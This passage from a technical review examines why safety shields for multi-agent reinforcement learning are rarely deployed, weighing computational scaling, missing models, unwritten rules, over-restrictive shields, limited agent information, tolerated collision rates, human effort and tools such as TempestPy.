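Some reviews also misstate what grows exponentially. In an ordinary safety game, the backward pass takes time linear in the size of the graph, but the number of states grows exponentially as engineers add variables or agents. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that building the automaton for a shield takes exponential time in the number of discrete states, and Garg and colleagues write that shield synthesis scales exponentially with the size of the abstraction. If "size" means the number of states, both statements are wrong for such a game. Taken literally, they would make a model with a thousand states infeasible to solve, yet programs routinely solve models with millions.

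For continuous systems, how fast computation grows also depends on the method. Krasowski and colleagues put the limit of Hamilton-Jacobi grids at four state variables, slightly lower than other estimates. They contrast this with set-based reachability, which follows a set of states forward in time as a single geometric shape. For most kinds of shape, the computation grows only polynomially with the number of variables. The method is less general, because it cannot represent arbitrary sets.

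They also ran into a computing limit themselves. They computed safe sets for a pendulum with two state variables and a simulated drone with six, and stored each set compactly as a sum of line segments. To check actions, however, they needed a list of each set's flat faces, and they report that this conversion takes too much computation for systems with more variables. A sum of 20 segments in six dimensions can have about 31,000 faces, and a sum of 40 segments in twelve dimensions can have 4.6 billion. They give no computing times, but they encountered this limit with a single drone.

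### Few applications even with one agent

Krasowski and colleagues searched for papers on safe or verified reinforcement learning and found 620. Of these, 160 looked relevant and 47 described methods with hard guarantees during both learning and use. At most six of the 47 included physical experiments. The applications were mostly aircraft, driving, power systems, robot arms and standard test problems, with no category for teams. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly reports that researchers first applied shielded learning to computer games and only recently to robotics and driving.

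These counts cover research papers, not installed systems, but they suggest that hard guarantees are uncommon outside simulation even for a single agent. The growth of joint states cannot explain the single-agent case. Computation may still be part of the reason, since even one robot arm can have too many variables to represent on a grid.

### Missing models and unwritten rules

A safety guarantee needs a model that covers every safety-relevant behaviour the real system might show. Krasowski and colleagues say that provably safe methods do not apply where no such model exists. Engineers can check that a model allows every behaviour they have recorded on the real system, but recordings may miss rare events. Perception is another gap, because a shield can keep a robot out of states marked "collision" but cannot ensure that the camera software recognises an obstacle.

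Games and simulators help to show whether the obstacle to shielding is a missing model or computation, because their designers know every rule. If missing models were the main obstacle, central shields for large simulated teams would be common. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had complete knowledge of their grid maps and still could not compute a central shield for three agents, so the obstacle there was computation, at least with the general-purpose program they used. A missing model would be the obstacle for a robot with three or four state variables if nobody could predict how it slides on gravel.

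A formal rule may also be unavailable. Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023) report in *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that most methods assume someone has already written the formulas, although this takes expert knowledge and some requirements are hard to define. One of their examples is a robot that must not serve alcohol to minors. The formula is short, but someone still has to decide how the robot recognises a minor. Some programs infer the rule from experience as an automaton, but most assume error-free detectors for the relevant events. Others learn the rule from human feedback, which takes considerable effort to provide.

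Users can also state the rule in ordinary language. In one method the survey describes, a language model turns the rule and a text description of the situation into lists of numbers, and comparing the two lists gives the cost used in training. The user doesn't have to learn temporal logic, but the comparison can be wrong, so the method loses the guarantee.

Central shields for large teams are missing even for collision avoidance, where the rule "never a collision" takes one line for a team of any size. The difficulty of writing rules therefore explains little in this case. It may explain much more in hospitals or offices, where people disagree about what counts as harm.

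### Shields that forbid too much

A strict shield can reduce reward by more than its users will accept. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a simulated drone that delivers a package past buildings, in wind that has a 5 per cent probability of blowing it off course. The three shields look 20 steps ahead and allow a crash risk of 0, 3 or 5 per cent. With the shield that allowed no risk, the drone took a long way round and ended with a lower reward. With either of the other shields, it flew between the buildings, learned faster and earned more reward than a drone without a shield.

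The benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues also shows that protection need not reduce reward. They trained agents to stabilise the simulated drone with five learning algorithms, ten times each, and compared three kinds of protection. The first replaced an unsafe action with a random safe one, the second moved it to the nearest safe action, and the third restricted the agent's choice in advance. No protected agent violated the rule, while unprotected agents did so during training. Random replacement gave the highest average reward. When agents were also penalised for every correction, both methods that correct actions gave more reward than the average unprotected agent received. The test covers one small task with a single agent, so it is weak evidence about crowded spaces.

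Limits on computation can make a team's shield more restrictive. A central shield blocks only the actions that must be blocked under the model, but engineers who cannot compute one have to use regional, local or pairwise shields, which block more. Garg and colleagues cite an experiment in which a central safe controller completed more tasks than one that considered only pairs of agents.

These explanations could be tested on a team small enough to use either a central shield or local ones. If its operators accepted the central shield but switched off the local ones, computing cost would be the underlying obstacle for larger teams, because it rules out a central shield for them. If they switched off both, a faster computer would not help, because the rule would be too strict for the task.

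### Agents with too little information

Local shields may also be too cautious because the agents lack information. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a car that cannot see around a corner. A shield could require every action to be safe in all the situations that fit the car's observations, but this may leave the car almost no freedom to move. Messages from other cars would help, but Garg and colleagues note that messages can arrive late, get lost or come from a malicious sender. They add that many existing methods ignore these problems or need domain-specific information. Cars from different manufacturers may also have competing goals and no reason to share their plans.

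A shield can be nearly useless when agents have poor information, even if it takes little time to compute. In the flashlight experiments by Melcer and colleagues, splitting the central shield without using past observations took almost no time, but with the slower flashlight the agents' reward fell below zero. Almost all of this loss came from what the agents could not observe or remember.

Researchers could isolate the effect of computing time by studying fleets in which one computer already receives every position and chooses every move, so that communication is not an obstacle to using a shield. If such fleets have shields when they are small but lose them as they grow, computing time is the likelier explanation. If they have no shields at any size, something other than computing time is the cause.

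### Accepting a measured collision rate

Many developers may not need a guarantee. Garg and colleagues report that ending a training run after a collision, or subtracting reward for it, is more popular among practitioners than methods with explicit safety constraints, because those methods have more parts and are harder to implement. This is an expert impression, as they give no usage figures. In the measured collision rates they collect, methods that relied on penalties often had no collisions with a few agents, but one had violations in more than 3 per cent of cases with eight agents, and another passed 3 per cent with twenty.

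Constrained learning needs no safety game, and free software for it has existed since at least 2019. Kushwaha and colleagues list several libraries, one of which, SafePO, supports teams. Developers deterred only by the time needed to compute shields could have switched to constrained learning, but according to Garg and colleagues, developers mostly use unconstrained methods. This suggests that they prefer simpler methods and tolerate some violations, although those who need a strict guarantee would have little reason to switch, since constrained learning does not provide one.

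The two explanations predict that shields will be common in different settings. If tolerance of accidents is the deciding factor, shields should be common wherever a single accident is extremely harmful or a regulator demands proof, even for large teams. If the amount of computation is the deciding factor, they should be common wherever few agents interact, even if accidents do little harm. The aircraft system ACAS X fits both predictions, because collisions are catastrophic and most encounters involve two aircraft. Encounters with a third aircraft are more informative. The developers wanted a joint table, but it was too large to compute, so they tolerated a risk measured in simulation instead.

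### Human work and tools that reduce it

Someone has to build the model, decide what to leave out of it, write the rule and connect the shield to the learning program. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* calls the lack of software for the last step the main obstacle to wider use, and modelling the next. Both its authors also co-wrote the earlier *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which listed computing effort as a drawback but not the lack of software. Neither paper measures how many projects failed for either reason, and the later one presents software to fill the gap it describes.

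That software is TempestPy, a Python library released in 2026 that builds on Tempest, a program that computes shields. Researchers previously had to run Tempest from the command line, extract the shield from a table of results, and write their own code to connect it to the learner. With TempestPy, they can specify the model, the rule and the tolerated risk in a few lines of code, for example a 5 per cent chance of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. The library then computes the shield and attaches it to environments that use Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning.

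The user usually also has to write a function that converts each observation into a state of the model. A mistake in this function can make the shield protect against the wrong situation. Only the software's own grid worlds, called MiniGridSafe, need no such function. In other environments, the user still has to provide the model.

TempestPy can also handle several players. The user names the players that the shield controls, and the program treats all the others as adversaries trying to cause a violation. In one test, a shielded agent learned to reach its goal past a patrolling adversary, while an unshielded one kept getting caught. The program still lists every state explicitly, which limits it to small models. Its developers plan to add symbolic methods and automatic translation for PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent environments.

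The tool makes it possible to test what has limited the use of shields. If human work has been the main obstacle, shields should now spread across all problems with small models, including those with teams of two or three agents. If the main obstacle for large teams is the computation required, those teams will remain without central shields even if the software becomes easier to use.

Human work grows differently from computing time. Once an engineer has described one robot, the description can serve for every identical robot, so a model of ten robots takes little more writing than a model of two. Dividing a shield among agents reduces the computation but adds human work. Brorholt and colleagues computed a divided shield for the line of cars in a few seconds, when computing it whole would have been impossible, but they first had to work out what each car's behaviour must guarantee for the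 others.

### Proofs written by AI

AI has begun to reduce the time experts spend on a related kind of work. Language models can now write machine-checkable proofs about existing software, a task that used to take experts years. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years.

Making it easier to prove programs correct does not by itself make a central shield smaller. A shield program has to work out which joint actions are safe in every joint state, which for four warehouse robots means more than sixty billion entries if the program stores them one by one. A proof that the finished program contains no bugs would make its output more trustworthy, but the program would still have to compute every entry. The worst-case bounds on safety games apply to any algorithm, including one that an AI system designs.

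A proof can help when it uses a general argument instead of listing the joint states. Suppose each cell of the warehouse floor has one token. A robot may enter a cell only if it holds that cell's token, and it may hand the token on only after it has left. If no two robots share a cell at the start, none ever will, because both would need the cell's only token. Two neighbours also cannot swap places, because each would need a token that the other cannot yet give up. The argument considers one move at a time and holds for any number of robots.

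This rule is less permissive, because a robot cannot enter a cell as another leaves it. It also requires the robots to exchange tokens, and it doesn't prevent a deadlock in which four robots in a square each wait for the next one's token. Someone has to design such a rule and check that the robots can still do their work.

AI could help most with this step. A language model could propose promises for local shields, and a program could check them and return any counterexample. Each check needs only a small local model if the promises have a fixed order. When promises depend on one another, the certification method of Adalat and colleagues builds the joint product, which still grows exponentially. A general proof might avoid this product, but only if the system is regular enough for such a proof to exist.

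Yu and colleagues also suggest that language models could supply some of the knowledge that experts now write by hand. A proof checker would catch a faulty proof, but not a rule that fails to express what people meant. For example, it would accept a correct proof that two robots never occupy the same cell, even if the model of the robots still allowed them to collide while swapping cells. People would therefore still have to review the rule and compare the robot model with the real robots.
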